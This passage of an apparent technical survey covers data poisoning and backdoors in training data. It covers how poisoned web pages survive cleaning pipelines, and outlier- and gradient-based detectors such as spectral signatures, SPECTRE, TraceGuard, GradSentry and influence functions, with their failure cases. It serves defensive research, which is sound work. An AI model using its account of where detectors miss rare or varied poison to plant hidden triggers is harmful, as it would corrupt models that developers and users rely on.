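Poison Fountain's errors are not known to change a trained model's behaviour, so the researchers also tested three published poison sets that do. One contained backdoored reviews, another targeted code-completion models, and the third targeted a chat model's refusals. Each poisoned document had a clean counterpart. In every comparison, poisoned and clean documents survived cleaning at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other, and in some, the poisoned documents survived more often.

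Detectors designed to find unusual text also did poorly on data that users contribute for fine-tuning. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones. The best detector caught 39% of the poisoned examples, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Five of the ten set-ups found no poison.

### Poison found in public datasets

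Zhang and colleagues also looked for the tools' output in Common Crawl. They found eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving generated pages, then downloaded every copy the archive had saved from them between January and June 2026. The archive held generated pages from three of the addresses, totalling 704 captures and 564 distinct documents. Of these documents, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from a trap built by a blogger and 14 from Poison Fountain.

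A page in the raw archive may never reach a training set. FineWeb is a finished dataset, but its crawls end in mid-2025, before any of these captures. The researchers therefore searched two of its crawls, containing more than 443 million documents, for 36 other Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had saved earlier, in 2025. They found one, with a timestamp that matched the archived copy to the second. The language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page in 36 is close to the 3% survival rate they had measured by running archived Nepenthes pages through their copy of the pipeline, which suggests that the copy imitates the real one fairly well.

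The blogger's trap would probably have done better. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69% of its archived pages, and C4's kept 64%. Rule-based filters rejected none of them, and only duplicate removal and DCLM-baseline's classifier removed any.

These 564 documents are unlikely to harm a model. They outnumber the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but those 250 all taught the same response to the same trigger. The pages from Poison Fountain and the traps share no trigger, and Poison Fountain's errors differ with every request. The researchers did not train models on the documents, which are better evidence that strangers' text gets through cleaning than that it has done any damage.

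### What cleaning does remove

Cleaning works well against repetition. Most of the blogger's pages reused a small pool of text under different addresses, so the 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. A developer who removes duplicates would train on each of those texts about once, however many addresses it appeared at.

Blocklists can remove a known source completely, regardless of how well its pages are written. The operators of all three captured addresses had announced them publicly, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers watch for such announcements. This would miss website owners who pass Poison Fountain's output on to crawlers from their own addresses. Graf and colleagues propose that developers remove comments, filter them separately from the rest of the page, or compare successive copies of a page and treat new comments with more suspicion. They have not tested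 how much poison these measures would catch.

Quality filters also work against visibly garbled text. *Winter Soldier* (2025) used an optimisation program to write poison that taught a model a secret response which never appeared in the training data. The program was not designed to produce readable prose, and the samples were jumbles of unrelated words and fragments. A standard quality classifier rated them all as low quality, and a perplexity filter could also have removed them.

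Cleaning might also have weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoor, which produced gibberish. They placed their 250 documents directly in the training data, after the point where a developer would have filtered it. If someone published the same documents on the web, the filters would probably remove some of them, and a rewriting step would destroy most of the gibberish in the rest.

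## Poisoned samples as outliers in a model's internal representations

The filters in a curation pipeline examine only the data. A developer can instead train a model on suspect data and examine how it processes each sample. For any input, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations, which make up the sample's representation at that layer. A list of 4,096 activations is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, so a developer can measure which samples lie close together.

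Suppose someone adds pictures of trucks with one altered pixel to a training set and labels them "deer". The trained model classifies both real deer and altered trucks as "deer", but for different reasons. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, argued that the activations should reveal this difference. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added that training amplifies this difference because the pixel alone predicts the label. Their method failed when they applied it to the raw images, where one pixel accounts for little of the variation.

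### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues gave this procedure for a classifier:

1. Train a model on the untrusted data.
2. Take all *n* samples with one label and compute their representations, R(x₁) to R(xₙ).
3. Subtract the average representation, R̄, from each.
4. Find the top singular vector, *v*. This is the direction, with length 1, along which the centred points vary most.
5. Give each sample the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · *v*)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
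6. Remove the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples expected.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, then retrain the model from scratch.

The method works if the poisoned samples are numerous enough and far enough from the clean ones. Let ε be the poison fraction within the class, μ_c and μ_p the average representations of the clean and poisoned samples, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

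‖μ_c − μ_p‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold on the distance along *v* puts less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. The gap between the groups adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖μ_c − μ_p‖² along the line joining their averages. When this is large compared with the natural variation, *v* points roughly along that line.

### An example with ten samples

Suppose a class has ten samples and each sample's representation has two numbers. Eight samples are clean, with two at each of the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The other two are poisoned, and both are at (0, 10).

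The average is (0, 2). Subtracting it moves the clean samples to (±1, −1) and (±1, −3) and the poisoned ones to (0, 8). The squared horizontal values add up to 8 and the squared vertical values to 168, so *v* is vertical. The clean samples score 1 or 9, and the poisoned ones score 64. Removing the three highest-scoring samples (1.5 × 2) removes both poisoned samples and one clean sample. The separation condition holds because the squared gap, 100, is greater than 6σ²/ε = 6 × 1/0.2 = 30.

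If the clean samples are spread sideways to (±5, ±1) and the poisoned ones stay where they were, the horizontal sum rises to 200 and *v* becomes horizontal. Every clean sample then scores 25 and the poisoned ones score 0. The method removes three clean samples and none of the poisoned ones, which raises the poison fraction from 20% to 29%. Meeting the condition would now require a squared gap of 750.

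Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added poisoned images equal in number to 5% or 10% of one class. In 9 of the 16 main runs, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst run, it removed 193 of 250, a recall of 77%. After retraining, the models' error rate on images with the trigger was at most about one percentage point higher than that of a model trained on clean data.

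The procedure removes many clean samples. The developer does not know which class the attacker chose, so the procedure removes samples from all ten. If the developer allows for 500 poisoned images, it removes 7,500, of which at least 7,000 are clean, or 14% of the clean data. If the dataset contained no poison, all 7,500 would be clean.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues looked for two groups of samples instead of one direction. They separated the samples by label and compressed each sample's activations in the last hidden layer to ten numbers. They then ran 2-means on each label's samples. This algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

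As the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, 2-means always produces two groups, whether or not the data contains poison. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed three ways to tell whether one of the groups is poisoned:

- **Retraining without the group.** The developer trains a new model without the group and has it classify the missing samples. Clean samples mostly get their original label back. Poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from.
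- **Comparing sizes.** Clean classes split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the smaller group usually contained about 15% of the samples.
- **Measuring the fit.** A silhouette score measures how clearly the two groups separate. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but for one class of road signs it was 0.09 with or without poison.

The first worked best but needs another training run. In the original experiments, with 10% poison in MNIST, the method correctly classified 99.97% of samples as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% when the researchers clustered the raw images. It made no errors on road signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on film reviews with 10% poison in the negative class. In the reviews, the most typical words of the smaller group included "good" and "fun", which a person could recognize as odd for negative reviews.

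These are high poison fractions and easy datasets. In the stretched version of the ten-sample example, 2-means also fails. It minimises the total squared distance from samples to their group's centre. That total is 208 when the groups are poison and clean samples, but only 175 when they are left and right, with the poison on one side. The groups then contain six and four samples, so comparing their sizes would not reveal the poison either.

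### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, addressed the problem of clean data that varies most in some direction unrelated to the poison. Their method first reduces the representations to their top *k* directions. It then estimates the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean samples with a robust estimator, one that a small fraction of bad samples cannot shift far. Finally, it rescales every reduced representation *h*:

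*h̃* = Σ̂^(−1/2)(*h* − μ̂).

This step, called whitening, gives the clean data the same variance in every direction, so the poison stands out more. In the stretched example, the clean variances are 25 horizontally and 1 vertically. Dividing the horizontal values by 5 restores the original layout, in which the poison was easy to find.

The estimate has to be robust. In the example, the ordinary variances, computed with the poison included, are 20 and 16.8. Rescaling by these makes the total variance 1 in both directions, so there is no longer a top direction. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a more general example in which filtering fails to reduce the poison fraction if whitening uses ordinary estimates or is omitted.

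SPECTRE also replaces the score. With Σ̃ as the covariance of all the whitened samples and I as the identity matrix, the new score is

τ = *h̃*ᵀQ*h̃* / Tr(Q), where Q = exp[α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)].

At α = 0 every direction counts equally, and as α grows the top direction dominates. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4. In one test, 69 of 250 poisoned images remained after filtering with all directions counted equally, and 30 remained with α = 4. In another, 118 of 500 remained after filtering with only the top direction, and none remained with α = 4.

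The table shows how often a one-pixel backdoor worked on CIFAR-10 after each defence and retraining. Percentages in the first column are relative to the clean images in the target class.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (10%) | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 (5%) | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 (2.5%) | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

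With 125 poisoned images, the older defences made the attack more successful, because they removed clean images and left most of the poison. The clustering figures are for a simplified version of the defence that removed a random part of one cluster. Spectral signatures failed at 5%, unlike in Tran and colleagues' own tests at that fraction. The results probably differ because the two groups used different classes and triggers.

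SPECTRE also detected poisoned images with correct labels, which a person checking labels would accept. It found all 62 such images in each of three tests, while spectral signatures found none and clustering found between two and five.

The number of samples needed for a reliable covariance estimate grows with the square of the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 images per class, the researchers had to reduce the data to a much smaller number of dimensions, *k*. No fixed *k* worked for every attack, and at *k* = 20 the method missed all the poison in at least one case. Choosing *k* automatically removed at least 87% of the poison in every case, but the developer still has to supply an estimate of the poison fraction.

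### When the poison does not stand out

Rare poison is the most serious problem for these methods. For 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the separation condition requires a gap of √(6/0.00000025), or about 4,900 standard deviations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller gap might be enough. But the gap would still have to be about 2,000 standard deviations for the poison to add as much variance in one direction as the clean data already has. The 62 poisoned images that SPECTRE found were equal to 1.2% of their class, a fraction about 50,000 times as high.

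Class labels make the search easier because they restrict the comparison to similar samples. Pretraining text has no class labels. If a developer pools all the documents, the differences between recipes, court judgments and program code will dominate the top directions. The developer could group documents by topic or source instead. If all 250 poisoned documents were in one group of 100,000, the required gap would drop to about 49 standard deviations, but an attacker's documents may not all be in the same group.

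The methods also work only if the poisoned samples share a feature that the model represents. When Hayase and colleagues varied the trigger between poisoned images, spectral signatures failed even with 500 such images. Set-level poison is even harder to detect because its samples may share no visible feature.

Finally, the developer has to train a model to find the poison, then train again without it. This is affordable for a small classifier but would roughly double the cost of pretraining a language model. Using a smaller model to find the poison would be cheaper, but the poisoned samples may not stand out in its representations if the backdoor does not form at that size.

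### Tests on language models

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes searching for outliers among a model's representations as a common defence against poisoning. Tests on language models, mostly during fine-tuning and at high poison fractions, have given mixed results.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a clustering method called CUBE on data for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B to answer questions. The tests covered four datasets and four kinds of trigger, with 10% of the samples poisoned. CUBE's recall was 98.2 to 100%, but its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was only 31 to 71%. This implies a precision of about 19 to 55% and a false positive rate of roughly 9 to 48%.

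Even so, CUBE stopped the attack in all 16 set-ups. Losing so much clean data lowered the share of correct answers by at most about five percentage points, which a developer with plenty of fine-tuning data might accept. However, all the attacks taught the model to add the same misleading link to its answers, which gave the poisoned samples an obvious common feature. Clustering was also less accurate when the poison fraction was low or above half, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues proposed a score based on each sample's gradient instead.

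Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested spectral signatures on CodeBERT and CodeT5, two small language models for program code. They varied the number of top directions from 1 to 50, the model that supplied the representations and the share of data removed. In two-thirds of the attack scenarios, other settings worked better than the usual ones. For one attack that poisoned 5% of the data, the backdoor worked every time under the usual settings but only 4.29% of the time under better ones.

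A defender who doesn't know the attack can't easily find those settings, because no combination was best for every attack and measuring an attack's success requires the trigger. Le and colleagues also found that recall was only weakly related to how well the backdoor worked after filtering. They removed a fixed 10% or 15% of the data instead of guessing the poison fraction. If 1% of the data were poisoned, at least 90% of the removed samples would be clean.

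Poison in the feedback stage may be harder to find by looking for outliers in a model's internal representations. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present to illustrate how hard it is to detect backdoors from activations. The comparison used 313 harmful prompts and 313 harmless ones with similar wording. Real data would be noisier and more varied, which would make detection harder.

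### TraceGuard

TraceGuard, the filter for captioned images that Li and colleagues published in September 2026, computes representations with CLIP, an existing public model that places images and texts in a common space. Because TraceGuard does not train a model on the suspect data, the poison cannot affect the representations of other samples, but training also cannot amplify the trigger.

It compares the neighbours of each image with those of its caption. For sample *i*, one of its six measurements is

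S(i) = average over the 10 images most similar to image *i* of the similarity between their captions and caption *i*.

A low value means that similar images have different captions. Other measurements compare neighbours in the opposite direction, look for phrases that recur across the dataset, or test whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better. Unusual but harmless samples can also get extreme values, so TraceGuard makes five rankings from these measurements and first suspects the samples that are in the top 10% of several rankings. It then adjusts this group using rare phrases that its members share, or a sharp drop in the measurements.

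Li and colleagues compared this filter with three others on 19 poisoned image-text datasets. CLIPScore measures how well each image matches its caption. VDC uses vision-language models to check whether the image and caption are consistent. Detect-CLIP is the neighbourhood method from *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*.

| Filter | Mean recall | Mean false positive rate | Sets with recall of at least 90% |
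|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% | 19 |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% | 4 |
| CLIPScore | 36.5% | 4.6% | 6 |
| Detect-CLIP | 7.4% | 3.8% | 0 |

The averages hide large differences between attacks. CLIPScore found more than 93% of the poison in six sets but less than 27% in each of the other 13. It did well on several attacks with mismatched captions but found none of the poison in two sets where the image-caption pairs looked plausible. TraceGuard's recall never fell below 90%, but its false positive rate ranged from 0% to 16%.

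After training on the filtered data, the attack's success rate was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 sets, although in one of them the attack had barely worked even before filtering. The researchers also weakened five attacks without changing the poison fraction, and found that the more effective an attack was, the further its samples moved from clean values. This supports the idea that effective poison leaves a collective trace, but the trace did not always appear in the same measurement. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best single measurement found all the poison for one attack and only 28% for another.

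How much data was removed also mattered. When 20% of one dataset was poisoned, the attack's success rate was 97.6% after a fixed 5% of the samples was removed and 4.0% when TraceGuard set the amount. TraceGuard failed at lower fractions of the same poison because the measurements did not pick out the poisoned samples at all, rather than because of how much it removed.

### A detector with a theoretical bound

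In January 2025, *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* gave a mathematical guarantee for a test that compares a suspect dataset with one known to be clean. The test trains a model on each dataset. For an input *x* and a possible label *y*, it then uses each model to compute a p-value, which is the share of samples in the dataset that are at least as unusual as *x* with label *y*. A label is plausible if its p-value exceeds a threshold *t*. The test flags *x* if no label is plausible under both models.

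For example, given a picture of a truck with a trigger, the clean model might assign p-values of 0.60 to "truck" and 0.01 to "deer", while the model trained on suspect data might assign 0.02 and 0.70. The smaller p-value for each label, 0.02 for "truck" and 0.01 for "deer", is below *t* = 0.05. Neither label is plausible under both models, so the test flags the picture.

If both datasets are clean and independent of each other, the probability of a flag is at most

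1 − (1 − *t*)²,

or 9.75% at *t* = 0.05. This limits false alarms. The guarantee of detection comes from the definition of an effective attack, which requires the attacker's label to be implausible under the clean model and the only plausible one under the poisoned model. An attack that meets this definition always leaves the two models without a common plausible label.

The guarantee also assumes that the developer has a dataset known to be clean, that the list of labels is finite, and that the clean samples are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. Image classification can meet these conditions, but no one has a verified clean copy of the web to compare with a pretraining corpus. In the experiments, the suspect dataset was a poisoned copy of the clean one, so the two were not independent either.

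The researchers tested 500 new images with the trigger and 500 without it, so these rates apply to inputs to a trained model rather than samples in its training set. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 at *t* = 0.05.

| Poison fraction | Attack success | Triggered images missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 69% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
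| 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The test missed few poisoned images once the attack was reliable, as the theory predicts. But at the lowest poisoning fraction, one image in 50,000, it missed nearly half, and the attack still succeeded 69% of the time. The model could have seen up to 200 different poisoned images even at that fraction, because the researchers chose images to poison at random on each of 200 passes through the data.

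They also tried a subtler attack that makes small changes to correctly labelled images so that the model misclassifies one particular unaltered image. With 1.1% poison, the attack worked in 35 of 100 trials. The test missed 9% of the poison and had a false positive rate of 3%.

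## Losses, gradients and weight changes during training

Searching for outliers among a model's representations takes extra passes through the data. The loss on each sample, the gradients and the resulting weight changes might also reveal poison, and training already produces them.

### The curves a training team already watches

Training teams plot the average loss of each batch, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. They usually plot the size of the gradient too. A sudden jump in either curve can point to faulty hardware, a corrupted file or steps that are too large.

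The amount of poison in the 250-document study is far too small to show up in these curves. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 0.00016% of the tokens were poisoned. Suppose the average loss on those tokens was 5 nats higher than on other text, which means that the model typically gave them about 150 times less probability. The mean loss over the whole run would rise by

0.0000016 × 5 = 0.000008 nats.

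Chance variation in the average loss is larger than this shift. If the average loss differs from document to document with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the mean over the equivalent of 155 million documents has a standard error of 0.00004 nats, five times the shift. The team would also need an identical run without the poison for comparison. An attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is, so ten times as much clean text would make the shift ten times smaller.

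A single batch gives a stronger signal. One poisoned document of 1,680 tokens in a batch of 491,520 raises that batch's mean loss by 0.017 nats. But the batch contains the equivalent of only 293 documents, so its mean normally varies by about 0.029 nats, and more than a quarter of clean batches would be at least 0.017 nats above average. The gradient curve has the same problem, because the program averages the gradients over all the tokens in the batch, and only 0.34% of those tokens come from the poisoned document.

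Average loss for each source can be much more sensitive. If all 250 poisoned documents came from one website that supplied 1,000 documents, the site's mean loss would be 1.25 nats above normal, while chance variation for a site of that size would be about 0.016 nats. Some harmless sites would also stand out, such as one that publishes only tables or poems, but a person could check a short list of unusual sites.

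If the attacker used 250 different websites, only the losses of individual samples would help. The training program computes these before it averages them, so keeping them adds little computation or storage. A four-byte number for each of 155 million documents takes up 620 megabytes.

### Per-sample loss and perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so both rank samples in the same order and filters based on them are equivalent. The choices that matter are which text to score (the prompt, the answer or both) and which model to score it with.

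Poison can have a high loss because it contains a strange trigger or makes no sense. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, no model can average a loss below ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats, on tokens chosen at random. A good model's loss on ordinary web text is usually between 2 and 3 nats, so random gibberish is easy to find by its loss.

Poisoned samples can also have a low loss. An attacker who wants one response to one trigger will often repeat that response in every poisoned sample, and the model soon learns to predict it. Once the model gives each token of the planted response a probability of 99%, the loss is only 0.01 nats per token. The first few poisoned samples in a training run might therefore score high and the later ones low. Scoring every sample with a separate model avoids this change, but it can't show how quickly the model being trained learns the poison.

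Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, found that at a false positive rate of up to 5%, flagging high-perplexity inputs caught 2.8% of one kind of poison and none of two others. Flagging low-perplexity inputs would probably have caught more of this poison. But legal notices, page templates and other repetitive text also have low perplexity, and a developer who doesn't know whether poison will score high or low has to split the same number of false positives between the two. Neither method would catch fluent poison with an ordinary loss.

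### GradSentry

Two samples can have the same loss and still push the weights in different directions. A loss is one number, whereas a gradient has one number for every parameter, so it could reveal poison that the loss does not. GradSentry, which Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, reduces each sample's gradient to a score between 0 and 1. It runs before fine-tuning starts:

1. Compute the gradient of one sample's loss for the output layer only. This layer turns the model's last internal representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient is a matrix with 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns.
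2. Keep the first eighth of the rows and of the columns, to save time.
3. Find the 16 largest singular values of what remains, σ₁ to σ₁₆. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and the singular values are the strengths of those patterns.
4. Divide each singular value by the sum of all 16, which gives the shares p₁ to p₁₆.
5. Calculate the normalised entropy of the shares,

   H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

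A sample's score is 0 if one pattern accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The method plots the scores of all the samples as a smooth curve and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1, or at 0.7 if the curve doesn't have two clear peaks. It then removes every sample that scores above the threshold.

A simplified example uses three singular values instead of 16. If the first sample's values are 8, 1 and 1, their shares of the total are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.639, and dividing it by log 3 (1.099) gives a score of 0.58. If the second sample's values are 4, 3 and 3, the shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.089 and the score is 0.99. At a threshold of 0.7, GradSentry would keep the first sample and remove the second.

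Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry in the same 16 set-ups as the clustering method CUBE, with 10% of the data poisoned. GradSentry found all the poisoned data in every set-up, and the backdoor never worked after training on the filtered data. The table gives the precision implied by the published F1 scores for each trigger and question-answering dataset.

| Trigger | WebQA | FreebaseQA | CoQA | NQ |
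|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 56% | 99.6% | 99% | 95% |
| A fixed sentence | 58% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |
| Words in several parts of the prompt | 54% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |
| Biblical style | 55% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

GradSentry's performance depended heavily on the dataset but hardly at all on the kind of trigger. On WebQA, the scores of clean and poisoned samples overlapped, and GradSentry wrongly removed 8 to 10% of the clean samples. GraCeFul, which clusters gradients, removed no clean samples there. It missed about 11% of the poisoned samples, but the backdoor still failed, so GradSentry's higher recall brought no measurable benefit on that dataset.

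GradSentry has a clearer advantage when a developer doesn't know how much poison to expect. Its recall was 100% at every poison fraction from 1% to 90%. Its average F1 score was 82% at fractions up to 5%, which implies a precision of about 70%, and 99% at fractions above 50%. On a clean copy of WebQA, it removed 11% of the samples, compared with 48% for GraCeFul. On clean copies of the other three datasets, GradSentry removed less than 1%.

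The researchers' explanation for the high scores is that a poisoned sample has to teach the model two things at once, the normal task and the response to the trigger, which spreads the gradient over more patterns. The length of the answers might explain much of the effect more simply. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each token:

G = Σ (qₜ − eₜ)hₜᵀ,

where qₜ is the list of probabilities the model gave for token *t*, eₜ is a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others, and hₜ is the model's internal representation at that point. A sum of T such terms has at most T singular values above zero, so the score can't exceed log T / log 16. That limit is 0.40 for three tokens and 0.70 for seven. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, a clean answer of a few words can't score high. The misleading link in every poisoned answer made it much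 longer.

If length is the main cause, GradSentry would flag long, harmless answers in a chat dataset and miss poison that changes a single word. Tests on datasets where clean and poisoned answers have the same length would show whether length is the main cause.

The choice of layer also matters. When Zhao and colleagues used certain middle layers, the automatic threshold flagged every sample. They also designed an attack to lower GradSentry's scores. GradSentry still found all of the poison from that attack, but they discuss a possible stronger one.

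GradSentry, like other detectors, would struggle when poison is very rare. Even at its lowest false positive rate, 0.06%, it would wrongly flag 600,000 documents in a billion. If only 250 documents were poisoned, they would not form a visible second peak, so the method would fall back on its fixed threshold of 0.7. However, the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82 across models and datasets.

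### The cost of per-sample gradients

Ordinary training never produces a separate gradient for each sample. The program adds the samples' contributions together as it goes, which saves memory. A full gradient for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing one for each of 5,000 fine-tuning samples would take 70 terabytes.

GradSentry avoids this by using only the output layer and keeping one score per sample. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, one processor would need 36 to 90 days to score 155 million documents. Web documents would take longer because they are longer than these questions and answers, but a company with thousands of processors could still run it.

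Reddy and colleagues at DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, and the University of Illinois reduced the cost of comparing gradients. Their method, which Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, call SimpleLoRIF, uses only the last four blocks of layers. It compresses each layer's gradient to a matrix of 32 by 32 numbers using fixed random projections, then keeps only the strongest pattern in that matrix. This pattern is the product of two lists, *u* and *v*, with 32 numbers each. The similarity of two samples, *a* and *b*, is then

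s(*a*, *b*) = Σ (u_a · u_b)(v_a · v_b),

summed over the layers. It is large when both samples push the weights in the same direction. Eight Nvidia H100 processors compressed the gradients of 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the trained model would change if one training sample counted for slightly more or less. The exact answer would require retraining the model without the sample, once for every sample in the dataset. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the standard estimate of a training sample *z*'s influence on the loss for a test example:

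I(*z*, *z*_test) = −∇L(*z*_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

Here ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the training sample, and ∇L(*z*_test) is the gradient on the test example. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights change. A positive result means that giving the sample more weight would raise the test loss, while a negative result means it would lower the test loss, so the sample helped the model produce the test example.

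Suppose a model has one parameter, the test gradient is 2, the sample's gradient is 3 and the curvature *H* is 4. The sample's influence *I* is −2 × 3 / 4 = −1.5. Removing one of *n* samples changes the test loss by about −*I*/*n*, so with 1,000 samples the loss would rise by about 0.0015.

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 5 × 10^19 entries, too many to store, so practical methods approximate H or leave it out. Methods that leave it out, such as SimpleLoRIF, only check whether the two gradients point the same way. The formula also assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss. Training of large networks usually stops before that, so influence estimates can differ from what retraining would show.

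When developers use influence functions before release, nobody has seen the model misbehave, so the test examples have to be ordinary validation data or examples of behaviour the developers fear. Once someone has seen a bad output, developers can use it as the test example and search for the training samples that made it more likely.

### Screening data before release

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, June 2026) used influence to screen fine-tuning data for models that summarise documents. The poison had no trigger. It taught the models to reverse a document's sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or portray demographic groups unfairly.

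The defence first fine-tunes a model on the suspect data and estimates each sample's influence on 1,000 clean validation documents. It then selects the 20% of samples with the largest influence in either direction and checks their content. It flags summaries that have the opposite sentiment to the document, contradict it, describe some groups much more negatively than others, or are labelled toxic by a safety classifier.

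The tests covered nine models. When 10% of the dataset was poisoned, the most influential fifth of the data contained 71 to 86% of the poisoned samples, depending on the model and the kind of poison, so 36 to 43% of the samples in that fifth were poisoned. The content checks raised precision to between 86% and 96%.

The content checks run only on the most influential fifth of samples, but in every set-up the published recall (84 to 94%) is higher than the share of all the poison that falls in that fifth. The published figure probably counts only the poison that reached the checks, in which case the defence as a whole found about 60 to 80% of the poison.

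Thota and Nilizadeh also simulated an attacker who spread the poison evenly over samples of high, medium and low influence. Recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8% and precision from 89.2% to 84.6%. Only a third of the poison was highly influential, so if this recall also leaves out samples that never reached the checks, much more of the poison went undetected than the 73.8% figure implies.

The influence estimates took 14 minutes for the smaller models and about three hours for the larger ones. To reverse the effect of the flagged samples, the researchers then trained the model to predict them less well. This took another 14 minutes and removed 85% of the bad behaviour on average. Retraining without the flagged samples took 18 minutes and removed all of it, so retraining is the better choice for small models.

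A backdoor would be harder to find by this method, because a backdoored sample mainly changes the model's behavior when the trigger is present and may have almost no influence on the loss on clean validation data. Poison without a trigger does affect that loss, because it changes how the model treats ordinary documents.

Reddy and colleagues instead started with a set of unsafe answers. They compared the gradients of these answers with those of each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, and removed the 20% of examples that were most similar. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated method of overcoming refusals. Much of the removed data looked harmless, such as records of failed tool use and arithmetic problems told as stories. Nobody had planted poison in Tulu 3, so the experiment could not measure what share of poisoned examples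 the method catches. A developer would also have to guess which behaviour an attacker wanted.

### When influence estimates are too small

A screen that ranks samples by influence can miss poison if the influence estimates are wrong. Rubinstein and Hopkins showed in *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) that the standard formula tends to underestimate the effect of removing a sample when a model has many parameters relative to the amount of data. The formula keeps H fixed, but removing a sample also removes its contribution to H, so the weights move further than the formula predicts.

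For simple models such as logistic regression, a classifier that weights each input feature and adds them up, the correction is

rescaled influence = standard influence / (1 − *h*),

where *h* is the sample's leverage, roughly its own share of the curvature in the direction it pushes the weights. In the one-parameter example, most samples would supply about a thousandth of the curvature, and the correction would be negligible. If one unusual sample supplied three-quarters of it, *h* would be 0.75, and removing the sample would raise the test loss by 0.006 instead of 0.0015.

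Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on poison using a classifier that distinguishes trucks from cars. For each of many test pictures, they added the picture to the training data with the wrong label, retrained the classifier, and compared the estimated effect of removing the picture with the actual effect. The standard estimates were often far too small, while the rescaled ones were close to the actual effect. A detector based on the standard formula could therefore miss this kind of poison when one based on the rescaled formula would find it.

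The experiments covered only logistic regression on features extracted beforehand. The rescaled version still needs the inverse of H, so it is no easier to apply to a large language model. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect it to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

### Tracing a known behaviour to its source

Tracing is easier than screening in that the investigator has an example of the bad behaviour and can read just the ten or twenty top-ranked samples.

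Results so far are mixed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned. Each method was given a prompt that triggered the backdoor and had to find the poisoned examples. Methods that compared parameter gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar. A method that used gradients of the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

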